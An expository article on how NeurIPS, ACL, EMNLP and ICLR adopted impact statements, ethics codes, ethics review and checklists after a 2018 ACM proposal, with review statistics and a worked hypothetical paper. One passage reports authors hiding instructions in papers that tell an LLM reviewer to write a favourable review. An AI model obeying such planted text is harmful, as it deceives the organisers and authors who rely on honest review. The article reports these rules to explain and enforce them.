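# Impact statements and ethics review at ACL, EMNLP, ICLR and ICML after the 2018 ACM proposal

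## The 2018 ACM proposal and the NeurIPS requirement of 2020

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge each paper before the organisers accept or reject it. Several of the largest artificial intelligence conferences now use this process to make authors consider the harm their research might do. Three of them cover machine learning in general: ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). Two others deal with language technology: ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and EMNLP, short for Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing.

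Conference organisers have four instruments. An impact statement is a section of a paper that discusses the work's possible consequences for society. A code of ethics is a venue's written principles, which authors must acknowledge or follow and which can be grounds for rejecting a paper. Reviewers give a submission an ethics flag if it raises an ethical concern, and people chosen for the task then assess it in an ethics review. A checklist is a set of questions on research practice that authors answer when they submit. NeurIPS, which has used all four, introduced the statement and the review in 2020 and the checklist in 2021, and its ethics review chairs (2023) added a published code.

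### The FCA proposal

In March 2018, two years before NeurIPS required impact statements, twelve computer scientists called for something similar in *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018). They belonged to the Future of Computing Academy (FCA), part of a professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, described the academy as a group of young leaders in the field. The twelve argued that computing researchers praise the expected benefits of their work and leave out the damage, and compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects.

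Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Most authors already advertised the benefits of their work, so in practice reviewers would have to insist on the negative impacts. Authors would be expected to support each claimed impact with references to earlier research, inside or outside computing, or to reputable news reports. The proposal suggested a section near the end of the paper, next to "Limitations" and "Future Work", under a title such as "Broader Impacts". Hecht and colleagues thought that reviewers in many fields could apply the idea to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules, and cite the post as justification.

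Hecht and colleagues proposed a lenient initial test of what was "reasonable", under which authors should address a harm relevant to their paper if it had received significant media coverage. They expected researchers to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They answered that authors who promise benefits are already making predictions, though one-sided ones, and that some harms were obvious years in advance, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on drivers' jobs. This is a good reply to an author who promises benefits but a weaker one to a theorist who promises none, a case for which NeurIPS later made an exception.

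Hecht and colleagues proposed that if a paper would do more harm than good, its authors should first describe technology or policy that could offset the harm. If no such argument worked, reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical, because taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. A finished paper should still be published, but a researcher who keeps choosing antisocial projects should find it hard to get a job, tenure or promotion, as a plagiarist does. Reviewers would reject papers that misrepresented their impacts. One of their examples was a paper that predicts illness from people's behaviour or social media posts and discusses only the benefits of early diagnosis. Reviewers would reject it unless the authors also dealt rigorously with privacy, security and discrimination.

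They also foresaw boilerplate, stock statements copied from paper to paper within a research area. They discouraged it as a threat to rigour, but held that even this "will be an improvement upon the status quo", in which papers almost never mentioned negative impacts. Almost any requirement would improve on that. The proposal was a blog post in a series meant to start discussion, and they said it did not contain final, formal recommendations.

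To compare the rules, suppose a team writes a paper about a model it trained to infer emotions from recordings of call-centre workers. An employer supplied the recordings, and the authors do not report whether the workers agreed to this use. In the introduction, they promise better support for stressed staff and shorter waits for customers.

A reviewer who followed the FCA proposal would also ask about the model's possible harms. Managers could use it to monitor workers or to discipline those who sound impatient. The model might also misread some accents, and these errors could end up in performance ratings. The authors would have to discuss such effects with citations, and ideally suggest ways to limit the harm, such as a rule that only the worker sees the scores. Hecht and colleagues would let the paper through if it did this thoroughly, even if the harms still outweighed the benefits,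 but the reviewer should reject it if it kept only the positive introduction.

### The NeurIPS statement and ethics review

NeurIPS made its version compulsory early in 2020. Its *Call For Papers* (2020), the yearly document that sets the conference's submission rules, newly required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to cover both positive and negative outcomes.

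The NeurIPS (2020) FAQ for authors gave the practical details. The impact statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a discussion was "not applicable". For everyone else, the organisers offered model sentences about possible benefits and negative consequences, and about what could happen if the system failed. They also said that they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement.

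The FAQ also shows that the organisers knew of the FCA proposal, because they referred authors to the white paper and blog post by Hecht and colleagues for "additional motivation and general guidance". They recommended one other guide, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, a collection of unofficial suggestions by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The referral is a direct and public link to the FCA proposal, although recommending a text as guidance is not quite the same as crediting it with the idea.

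On the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (question 11) and whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns (question 12). A "yes" to question 12 was an ethics flag, which reviewers had to keep separate from their score. If the area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, shared the concern, the paper could go to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. Under the call for papers, the organisers could reject a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, if its methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias, or if its primary purpose was harm or injury.

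In the FCA proposal, Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to reject a paper for hiding its harms and publish one that admitted them. NeurIPS was milder in that it would not reject a paper over a poor statement alone, but stricter in that it could reject one because of the work itself.

The NeurIPS program chairs rejected no 2020 submissions for leaving out the broader impact statement, but they required it in the final version of accepted papers. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes the chairs as reporting that about 9% of submissions had no statement and that most had one of about 100 words.

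Ethics review affected far fewer papers but had stronger consequences. According to an account reproduced in Lance Fortnow's *The Ethics Board* (Computational Complexity, 2021), the chairs appointed an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The pool received only papers with both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews, which came to 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. The chairs rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors make specified changes. Some of the seven had to rewrite the impact section thoroughly, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. Fortnow could not tell from outside what criteria had led to the four rejections. He saw a fine line between rejecting a paper for an ethical violation and rejecting it because someone dislikes the result or the question.

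Hullman noticed that the two tracks together could discourage candour. A candid statement might alert a reviewer to a problem they would otherwise have missed, and they could then flag the paper. If the paper was rejected, the organisers could truthfully say that they had not rejected it for its statement, even though the statement had led to the flag. An author who knows of a hidden risk may therefore find it safer not to disclose it, which is the opposite of what Hecht and colleagues wanted.

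VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported a complaint from the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse that the policy would trivialise important issues. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, disagreed, saying that research now reaches industry so fast that its authors ought to think about how others will use it.

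Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS statement with older forms of oversight. University review boards look at a project before it starts, but mainly at risks to the people it studies. The NeurIPS requirement covered nearly all research and its later uses, but only once the work was complete. They also had evidence that researchers struggle to anticipate the effects of their work. When a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list possible environmental, health and societal risks, very few wrote about the environment and none about future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance. The NeurIPS organisers did provide some guidance, but a few model sentences and links do little to prepare researchers to predict,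 for example, how an emotion detector will affect a workplace.

The call-centre paper could not have used "not applicable" as its impact statement in 2020, because its introduction describes an application. It would have had to name a benefit and a risk, and the example sentences would have prompted some thought about what happens when the system gets an emotion wrong. Three vague sentences might have received a "no" on question 11, with no further consequence. Question 12 was the greater risk, because a reviewer worried about biased readings of workers' voices could have flagged the paper. If it was technically strong, ethics reviewers could then have asked for changes or advised rejecting it.

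### The checklist that replaced the statement

The compulsory section lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these issues. The chairs replaced the stand-alone statement with a checklist that also covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. Authors could now discuss negative impacts wherever it suited the paper. That discussion counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, so it took up space that authors could otherwise use for results.

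Ethics review continued separately and grew. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and this time sent them flagged papers regardless of technical merit, because they wanted to educate authors more than to police them. Eight papers received conditional acceptance and were all eventually accepted, while the chairs rejected one other paper.

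Ethics flags were inconsistent. In an experiment on consistency, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, and they agreed on only three. Whether a paper like the call-centre one reached an ethics reviewer therefore depended heavily on who read it first.

The checklist is still in force. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook makes it mandatory and states that authors need no section called "broader impacts". The NeurIPS guidelines for the checklist contain 16 questions, and the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and may add a short justification. A "no" is not in general a reason for rejection. Five of the questions bear on ethics most directly:

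- Question 9: have the authors read the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, and does the research conform to it?
- Question 10: did they discuss potential negative societal impacts, if that suits the scope of the paper?
- Question 11: are there safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse?
- Question 14: did they include the instructions they gave to human participants, and details of any pay?
- Question 15: did they describe the risks to participants and obtain approval from a review board, where this applies?

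Question 10 no longer covers positive impacts, which makes sense if authors mention them unprompted. The guidelines also narrow the duty to harms with a direct path from the work. For example, a paper that improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks doesn't need to.

Question 9 may be the hardest for the call-centre team. Under the code, authors who create a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. In 2020 a team could write a paragraph about society without saying how it got the recordings. That is harder in 2026, although the organisers still rely on the authors' own answers.

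### Tracing a rule to its source

Later venues adopted instruments that resemble these, but resemblance is weak evidence that one was based on another. Some venues name their precedent. NeurIPS did so in the 2020 FAQ, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for most ACL-family conferences, describes its checklist as "largely based on" the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Some reuse wording, as the ICML (2024) paper guidelines do with the NeurIPS question on negative societal impacts. In other cases, there is only a similarity. According to Prunkl and colleagues, some ACM conferences on computer networks had already reserved the right to judge the ethics of papers that used people's data before 2020. This resembles the NeurIPS ethics review, but the resemblance alone does not show that NeurIPS took the idea from them.

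Even shared wording does not prove that one venue borrowed from another, because both may have borrowed from a third party. The US National Science Foundation used "broader impacts" as a criterion for grants before the FCA wrote its proposal, and Hecht and colleagues mentioned that precedent.

Two documents associated with the ACM are easy to confuse. The ACM Code of Ethics is the association's professional code, while the FCA proposal is a blog post by Hecht and eleven co-authors. In the post, they suggested that research communities might one day base formal reviewer guidelines on the revised code, which was about to come out. But when a venue cites the code, as ACL did when it adopted it, that is not evidence that anyone there was following the FCA proposal.

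Beygelzimer and colleagues listed "ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts" among the sources of the 2021 checklist. They probably meant the FCA proposal, since reporting negative impacts was its whole subject. If so, they gave it more official standing than its authors had claimed.

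## Ethics review at ACL and EMNLP

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, publish mainly at conferences linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The association's annual meeting is also called ACL. Its other conferences include EMNLP and the meetings of its regional chapters, such as NAACL in North America and EACL in Europe. Between 2020 and 2022 the organisers introduced a code of ethics, ethics review, an optional ethics section in papers and a checklist. They named the document they had worked from for most of these.

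### From the ACM Code of Ethics to a checklist

Some language researchers wanted a code of ethics before the FCA proposal. In December 2016 Hal Daumé III asked on the blog nlpers, *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?* (2016). Daumé noted that the ACM and the Linguistic Society of America had codes, while ACL and the bodies behind NeurIPS and ICML did not. In a draft code copied almost entirely from existing ones, Daumé asked researchers to improve understanding of technology's "potential consequences (positive and negative)". One commenter had already raised the idea at an ACL board meeting, where "no one seemed interested".

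The association's executive committee adopted the 2018 ACM Code of Ethics on 5 March 2020, according to ACL's list of resolutions. It reworded a clause on violations so that members who notice a breach should consider reporting it to ACL. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm, respect privacy and evaluate the risks of their systems. The code has no provision for a section on these issues in research papers, and the committee did not mention the FCA proposal in its resolution.

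EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to cite the code in its call for papers. The organisers added the ethics policy on 10 March, five days after the resolution, according to the conference wiki ConfIDent. In the call, they required authors to honour the code and to discuss explicitly any ethical issues their paper might raise. They could reject papers that broke the code or dealt inadequately with legitimate concerns. The ACM Code was the only precedent they named for the policy. Unlike NeurIPS that year, EMNLP required this discussion only from authors whose work might raise an issue.

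The EMNLP organisers looked for ethics chairs only after reviewing had finished. Karën Fort and Dirk Hovy then handled 15 papers. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists eight conditional acceptances and six rejections among them, by far the highest share of rejections at any conference in that record. Perhaps only the most serious cases reached the chairs so late. That November, ACL's executive committee noted that it had no instructions for applying the code consistently across conferences (*2020Q4 Exec Meeting Minutes*, 2020).

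In their *Final Call For Papers*, the NAACL 2021 organisers gave authors extra space after the eighth page for "a broader impact statement or other discussion of ethics". "Broader impact statement" was the NeurIPS term, but the call does not credit NeurIPS. The section was optional, but the organisers would not accept papers on sensitive data or tasks if they did not discuss the issues.

ACL 2021, held jointly with IJCNLP, made the same offer of space. In the *Final CFP*, the organisers warned that sensitive papers with a poor ethics discussion might be accepted only conditionally. In the *Ethics FAQ*, they wrote that papers that raised ethical issues without discussing them would probably be rejected. They credited the NAACL 2021 ethics chairs with most of the FAQ's text and recommended Ashurst and colleagues' guide to the NeurIPS impact statement.

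The link became stronger in 2022 with the Responsible NLP checklist. In NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the program chairs named the 2021 NeurIPS checklist as a main source, along with two NLP papers, one on responsible data use and one on reporting experiments. They explained that earlier chairs had wanted reviewers to flag papers sooner and more consistently. Authors only need to point to the part of the paper that contains the information.

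None of these documents mentions the FCA proposal. The closest connection is indirect, through the sources of the NeurIPS checklist. Yonatan Bisk, one of the proposal's twelve authors, was an ethics chair of ACL 2023, but the code, the ethics review and the checklist were already in place by then.

### How NAACL 2021 reviewed flagged papers

Fort and the linguist Emily Bender co-chaired the NAACL ethics committee. They began work in September 2020, published guidance a month before the submission deadline and recruited 38 reviewers. The committee, including its chairs, represented 22 countries. Their NAACL report-back describes the subsequent review process in unusual detail.

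The ordinary reviewers had to decide whether to refer each paper to the ethics committee, separately from their view of its quality, and explain why. They referred 156 papers, about 8% of submissions. The chairs removed those that needed no further review, most of which had been referred without a reason, leaving 113. Two ethics reviewers read each of these. Neither could be from the authors' country, because the chairs wanted to protect committee members from possible repercussions at home.

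The ethics reviewers suggested improvements and looked for problems in the research and in how the authors described it, such as treating gender as something a program can infer from a name. Of the 113 papers, 83 were already heading for rejection or close to it, and the chairs made no recommendation on those. Of the other 30, they recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting 4.

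The program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing, made the final decision. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that they conditionally accepted seven papers, six of which got into the conference. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reproduces one of the letters asking authors to discuss the effects of deploying their technology, including who might suffer when it failed and whether it failed more often for marginalised groups. Authors had to meet the conditions by the deadline for final versions.

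Fort and Bender wanted the process to teach authors more than to punish them, so the committee reviewed all 113 papers, including those with poor technical scores, whose authors could use the advice in later work. The chairs thought it made no sense to sort papers into ethical and unethical, and knew that no committee could catch every problem. Standards were also still forming. Researchers broadly agreed that they should pay crowdworkers (people who label data online for small fees) fairly and report how they set the rate, but they had not settled how to collect text from websites ethically. It would be hard to justify punishing authors for breaking a rule nobody had agreed on yet.

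### The dispute over who should judge

The program chairs considered the review valuable but very difficult. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues found that most of the problem papers showed too little thought about consequences, possibly broke a website's terms of service or copyright, or treated human participants questionably. Discussing the consequences more fully fixed most papers with the first problem, though a few authors would have had to rethink the research itself. In disputes over terms of service, the ethics committee cited one clause and the authors another, and the program chairs felt they lacked the expertise to decide. The committee also objected to some studies that a university's institutional review board had approved.

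The program chairs therefore wanted to leave questions about participants to these boards and questions about terms of service to university lawyers. A board can spend months discussing a study with researchers before it starts, whereas a conference has only a few weeks after the work is done. The chairs suggested that ACL could run its own board for authors without access to one.

The ethics chairs replied that a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The program chairs thought this was essentially the same question. Their argument is strong on pay and consent, where a board has had time to hear the authors' explanations, but weaker on later uses of the technology. Bender noted in a December 2020 talk, *Societal impacts of NLP*, that boards mostly leave those uses aside. Bender added in *Incorporating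 ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* (2024) that the people a system affects often do not count as "human subjects" and that some researchers never ask a board.

Another objection is that ethics review threatens academic freedom. Bender discusses an EMNLP 2019 paper on predicting prison terms from criminal charges, using a model trained on Chinese court records. Leins and colleagues replied in 2020 that algorithms arguably should not take part in decisions about human freedom. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued in 2021 that the community should default to the most permissive position because researchers around the world hold different values. Bender answers that conferences already judge quality, and that ethical practice and scientific validity almost never conflict. This answer works well for a paper with badly collected data, but it doesn't settle the prison case,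 because people could object to using even a model that predicted prison terms accurately.

### The figures since 2020

The association approved a permanent ethics committee in 2021, which asks each conference's ethics chairs to record their numbers. The table lists the conferences whose chairs did so.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditional acceptance | Rejected on ethical grounds |
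|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Two rows are inconsistent. The EMNLP 2021 row lists 76 papers sent to ethics review but 145 accepted conditionally, which is possible only if the chairs also set conditions for papers they had not sent to review. Someone may have swapped the two numbers. The EMNLP 2023 row lists two rejections, but the chairs noted beside it that they ultimately rejected no papers for ethical reasons, so the two may have been recommendations to reject.

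The chairs also counted in different ways. The NAACL 2021 figures are the ethics chairs' recommendations, and the program chairs conditionally accepted only seven papers. The 51 conditional acceptances at ACL 2024 include papers with minor issues. The ACL 2025 chairs listed 68 such papers separately from their 36 conditional acceptances, so the total under the 2024 method would have been 104. The EACL 2026 chair was not entirely sure that the number of conditional acceptances was zero, and thought that some area chairs might have used the ethics reviews in their decisions anyway.

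ACL 2021 rejected no papers on ethical grounds, but according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), several that the ethics committee would have rejected had already failed the technical review, some for methodological faults connected with ethics. Reviewers had also referred about 50 papers to the committee in error. Roughly 115 others had familiar problems, such as data privacy or crowdworkers' pay, for which the chairs prepared standard texts. The committee had little more than two weeks between assigning papers and the deadline for reviews.

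These figures therefore cannot show whether ethics review has become stricter. They do show that it rarely ends in rejection. Even the ten rejections at ACL 2025 are few beside the 3,086 papers the conference accepted, a count from Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*

The ACL 2021 ethics committee hoped to make itself unnecessary. It regarded an ethical problem as a flaw in method, as relevant to a paper's validity as an error in a proof. On ACL-IJCNLP's *Ethics Reviewers* page, it predicted that all technical reviewers would eventually learn to recognise such problems, but EACL 2026 still had an ethics chair.

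### Ethics sections and Limitations sections

In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) found an ethics section in 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021, or 15.7%. The share rose to 23.3% at ACL 2022. They read the 90 sections from 2021 and noted the topics each mentioned, without judging how well the authors dealt with them.

Of these sections, 74% described benefits, 52% possible harms and 23% harms to vulnerable groups. Another 20% covered none of these topics. Benotti and Blackburn called most of these "disclaimers" because they only stated, for example, that the work carried no risk or that a review board had approved it. They did not object to disclaimers themselves, but worried that students would learn to write them mechanically.

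Sections in papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics review were longer, averaging 46 lines compared with 26 in other papers. They were also more likely to mention harms (69% against 43%) and vulnerable groups (38% against 12%). Benotti and Blackburn suggested that the review may have helped authors think more deeply, which is plausible because many had to revise their papers before publication. But reviewers probably flagged riskier papers, whose authors had more harms to write about, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the review itself.

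Benotti and Blackburn doubted that forcing authors to add an ethics section would be useful. ACL and EMNLP later required a related section, Limitations, in which authors describe the weaknesses of their work. EMNLP made it mandatory in 2022 and ACL in 2023, and ACL Rolling Review (ARR) adopted the rule in December 2023. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that under 10% of papers had such a section before the mandate. Of the 15,944 papers accepted at ACL and EMNLP under the mandate up to 2025, 95 (0.60%) lacked a dedicated section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. Every paper at EMNLP 2025 had a dedicated section.

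A mandate evidently gets authors to write a Limitations section, but it is less clear whether it makes them candid. The sections are short, with a median of about 140 words, though they now cover more kinds of limitation than in 2020. Thaeprasit and colleagues also noticed that authors often follow an admission with a promise of future work, which may soften it. In 2025, 90 papers had a Limitations section that stated no limitation outright. A compulsory ethics section would probably become just as common, and Benotti and Blackburn's disclaimers suggest that many authors would fill it with something similar.

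### The current rules and the call-centre paper

ARR has kept the ethics section voluntary. Under the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, parts of which date from late 2024, reviewers should not flag a paper just because the section is missing, but some conferences may reject a paper without review if it has no Limitations section. Every author must complete the checklist, which covers the work's potential risks, consent, pay, data protection and approval by an ethics board.

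The committee also discourages reviewers from flagging a paper just because it covers a sensitive topic, uses human annotators or belongs to a high-stakes field such as medicine, unless they have a specific concern. Reviewers who notice inadequate consent or a possible copyright violation should normally raise it in their ordinary review instead of flagging the paper. The ethics chairs check the flags and send about 4% of all submissions to a full ethics review, with one reviewer per paper instead of the two at NAACL 2021.

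Ethics reviewers must look for a risk of harm beyond the current norms of the field. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* instruct them to tie each problem to the ACL code and to suggest a remedy. They should not rely on national laws, since the authors may live elsewhere. For example, a reviewer should not object that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, but may ask whether they received a local living wage.

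The guidance is inconsistent on future uses. Under the ARR guidelines, authors' failure to consider harmful applications is an ethical issue. In its advice to organisers, however, the ACL Ethics Committee limits ethics chairs to how the authors did the research and excludes future uses "beyond what authors discuss". This narrower rule could benefit authors who don't mention a risky application.

The team with the call-centre emotion model could submit its paper without an ethics section if it included a Limitations section and a completed checklist. In the checklist, the team would have to address whether the workers consented to this use of their recordings, which the paper doesn't mention. That omission alone would lead a reviewer to question the team in the ordinary review. A reviewer who wanted a full ethics review would make a stronger case by explaining that employees may find it hard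 to refuse their employer, and that the model's errors on some accents could affect how they are treated at work.

If the ethics chairs agreed, an ethics reviewer could cite the code's sections on privacy, discrimination and avoiding harm. They might ask the authors to document consent, remove identifying details and test the model on different accents. The authors mention only benefits, so whether the reviewer could also raise the danger that managers would use the scores to discipline staff depends on which guidance the reviewer followed.

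The probable result is a request for changes. But if the workers never agreed, a better ethics section would not solve the problem. Fort and Bender likewise argued in 2021 that when data is collected in violation of people's privacy, nothing authors write afterwards can remedy it.

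## The ICLR code of ethics and the effect of ethics flags

In 2020, a few months after ACL adopted the ACM Code of Ethics, ICLR adopted its own code. It first applied to the 2021 conference, and all authors and reviewers had to acknowledge it. ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected papers, so researchers have been able to trace what authors did after a reviewer flagged their work.

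### What the code requires

The ICLR code, last reviewed in August 2020, has eight principles, among them contributing to society, avoiding harm, acting fairly and respecting privacy. Harm means any negative consequence, even of well-intended work. The code requires researchers who cause harm by accident to undo or reduce it as far as possible, and those who build harm into a system on purpose to make sure it is ethically justified. Researchers must also go beyond the law's requirements when they handle data, for example by taking precautions against collecting it without consent.

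Contributors should also discuss the wider impacts of their work "whenever necessary". The code does not define when that is, so authors make the first judgement. ICLR describes the code as guiding principles rather than prescriptive rules, but reserves the right to reject work "at any point" for violating it.

ICLR acknowledges that it borrowed from four sources:

- the ACM Code of Ethics
- the Code of Practice for Research of the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO)
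- the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity
- the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals

The code also credits community groups in machine learning. A longer list of influences includes the AI principles of Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The code mentions neither the FCA proposal nor NeurIPS, although NeurIPS had announced its impact statement only months before.

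Seven of the eight headings in the ICLR code closely follow the principles in the first part of the ACM Code. The FCA proposal also suggested basing reviewing rules on the ACM Code, but this similarity is the only sign of a link between the proposal and the ICLR code. The other three named sources all deal with honesty in research and publishing, which became important later.

ICLR has never made an ethics section compulsory. In the 2021 *Author Guide*, the organisers encouraged authors to add one if they thought their paper raised questions under the code. The 2026 guide recommends an "ethics statement" at the end of the main text, before the references. It can be up to a page long and does not count towards the nine-page limit. Authors who know of no ethical issue in their work can leave it out. ICLR kept this rule for 2027.

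### From a flag to an ethics review

According to ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, reviewers fill in a short form on each paper, stating whether it may violate the code and, if so, why. The area chair then works with the program chairs and the ethics board to resolve any flagged case.

ICLR's program chairs and ethics review chair described the 2023 ethics review process. Reviewers flagged 190 papers, or 3.8% of the 4,955 submissions listed in Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a collection of conference statistics. Five program chairs went through all 190 and sorted them by type of concern.

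| Concern | Who handled it |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism | Program chairs |
| Methods or models that may be biased | Program chairs if there was no deployment and no immediate harm, otherwise the Ethics Committee |
| Human subjects | Program chairs if there were no obvious risks, otherwise the Ethics Committee |
| No legitimate right to use the data | Senior program chair, general chair and ICLR's legal team |
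| Offensive language, or a case that was hard to settle | Ethics Committee |

The Ethics Committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. The chairs accepted five conditionally and called this a new experiment, though NeurIPS and NAACL had already used conditional acceptance. They accepted some of the others after the authors clarified matters and rejected the rest on technical merit. They reported no rejections on ethical grounds.

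The chairs gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Because they had limited staff and wanted every accepted paper to go through the process, they reviewed a lower-scoring paper only if they were considering it for acceptance. A weak paper could therefore receive a flag but no expert advice before it was submitted elsewhere. NAACL 2021, by contrast, had reviewed weak papers too.

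The team with the call-centre emotion model would have to acknowledge the code when submitting to ICLR. The ethics statement is optional, but omitting it would be unwise because the organisers list privacy and studies of human subjects among the topics for such a statement. Under the code, authors should also collect data with appropriate ethical approval and acknowledge this in the paper. A reviewer could therefore report a potential violation without speculating about how managers might use the scores.

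Under the 2023 criteria, the paper would probably go to the Ethics Committee because of the risk to workers. The legal team would also be involved if the employer had no right to share the recordings. If accents were the only concern and nobody had deployed the model, the program chairs might handle it themselves. With good technical scores, the researchers could expect conditional acceptance at worst, unless they could not show that the workers had agreed. With an average score of 4, the paper would probably be rejected, and the only ethical feedback might be a few sentences from the reviewer who raised the flag.

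### The code as a rule against AI-written falsehoods

ICLR has also used its code to enforce research integrity, which is a separate matter from the effects of research on society. In 2024, ICLR found plagiarism, papers submitted to two venues at once and signs of collusion between authors and reviewers. The organisers treated all three as violations of the code and set up a committee to examine the cases and recommend penalties.

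The 2026 program chairs extended this approach to large language models (LLMs). ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for what it produced. The chairs based the disclosure rule on the code's requirement to acknowledge all contributions to research, and the responsibility rule on its ban on deliberately false claims, fabricated data and misrepresented results. Because both rules rested on the code, the chairs could enforce them by rejecting papers, as the code allowed. They also treated a hidden instruction in a paper telling an LLM to write a favourable review as attempted collusion.

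The second rule stretches the code a little. An author who fails to notice that an LLM has invented a reference is careless, but has not made a *deliberately* false claim. ICLR's organisers dropped the word "deliberately" when they restated the policy during the reviewing period. They could instead have relied on the code's requirement that researchers report their findings accurately.

To enforce the rule, the chairs ran software that checked references against bibliographic databases and the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with suspect references. The chairs then rejected every paper confirmed to have invented references, without completing its review, and let authors appeal. ICLR (2026) does not give a separate total for these papers, but reports that they partly explain the relatively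 high number of rejections without a completed review that year, 779 among 19,525 submissions.

For 2027, ICLR requires a section on AI use, while the ethics statement remains optional. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose, for example, that they used an LLM to propose hypotheses or clean a dataset. The call-centre team would have to report using an LLM to clean its data, but would not have to include a section explaining whether the workers had consented.

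ICLR's code has since influenced ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. In 2025 the conference subscribed to the European research integrity code, according to its *Ethics* page for that year. The organisers drafted their own code in February 2026 and describe it in *Ethics* (2026) as "inspired by the ICLR Code of Ethics". They reuse many sentences from the ICLR code, including the right to reject work at any point, though at ECML PKDD this requires the steering committee's agreement.

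They also changed it in two ways. Authors must not make false claims, whether deliberately or "as the result of interaction with generative AI", which closes the gap in ICLR's wording, and they must check that the works they cite exist. But the organisers left out ICLR's request to discuss wider impacts in the paper, which is the part of its code closest to the FCA proposal.

### What authors changed after a flag

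Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed flagged papers after the conference announced its decisions, which is where most evidence about ethics review stops. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 public reviews, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. They found no public flags for 2021, possibly because reviewers that year filled in the ICLR ethics form separately from the review.

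Ethics flags rose about tenfold, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Submissions rose nearly sixfold over the same period, from 3,422 (Paper Copilot's count) to 19,525, so the share of papers with a flag rose only from about 3.1% to 5.6%. This increase does not necessarily mean that reviewers worried more about social harm, because the code also covers plagiarism and invented references.

At ICLR, 1,857 of the flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched a catalogue of scholarly works for later versions, which often had new titles or different co-authors. They read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions. For each resubmission, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

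| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

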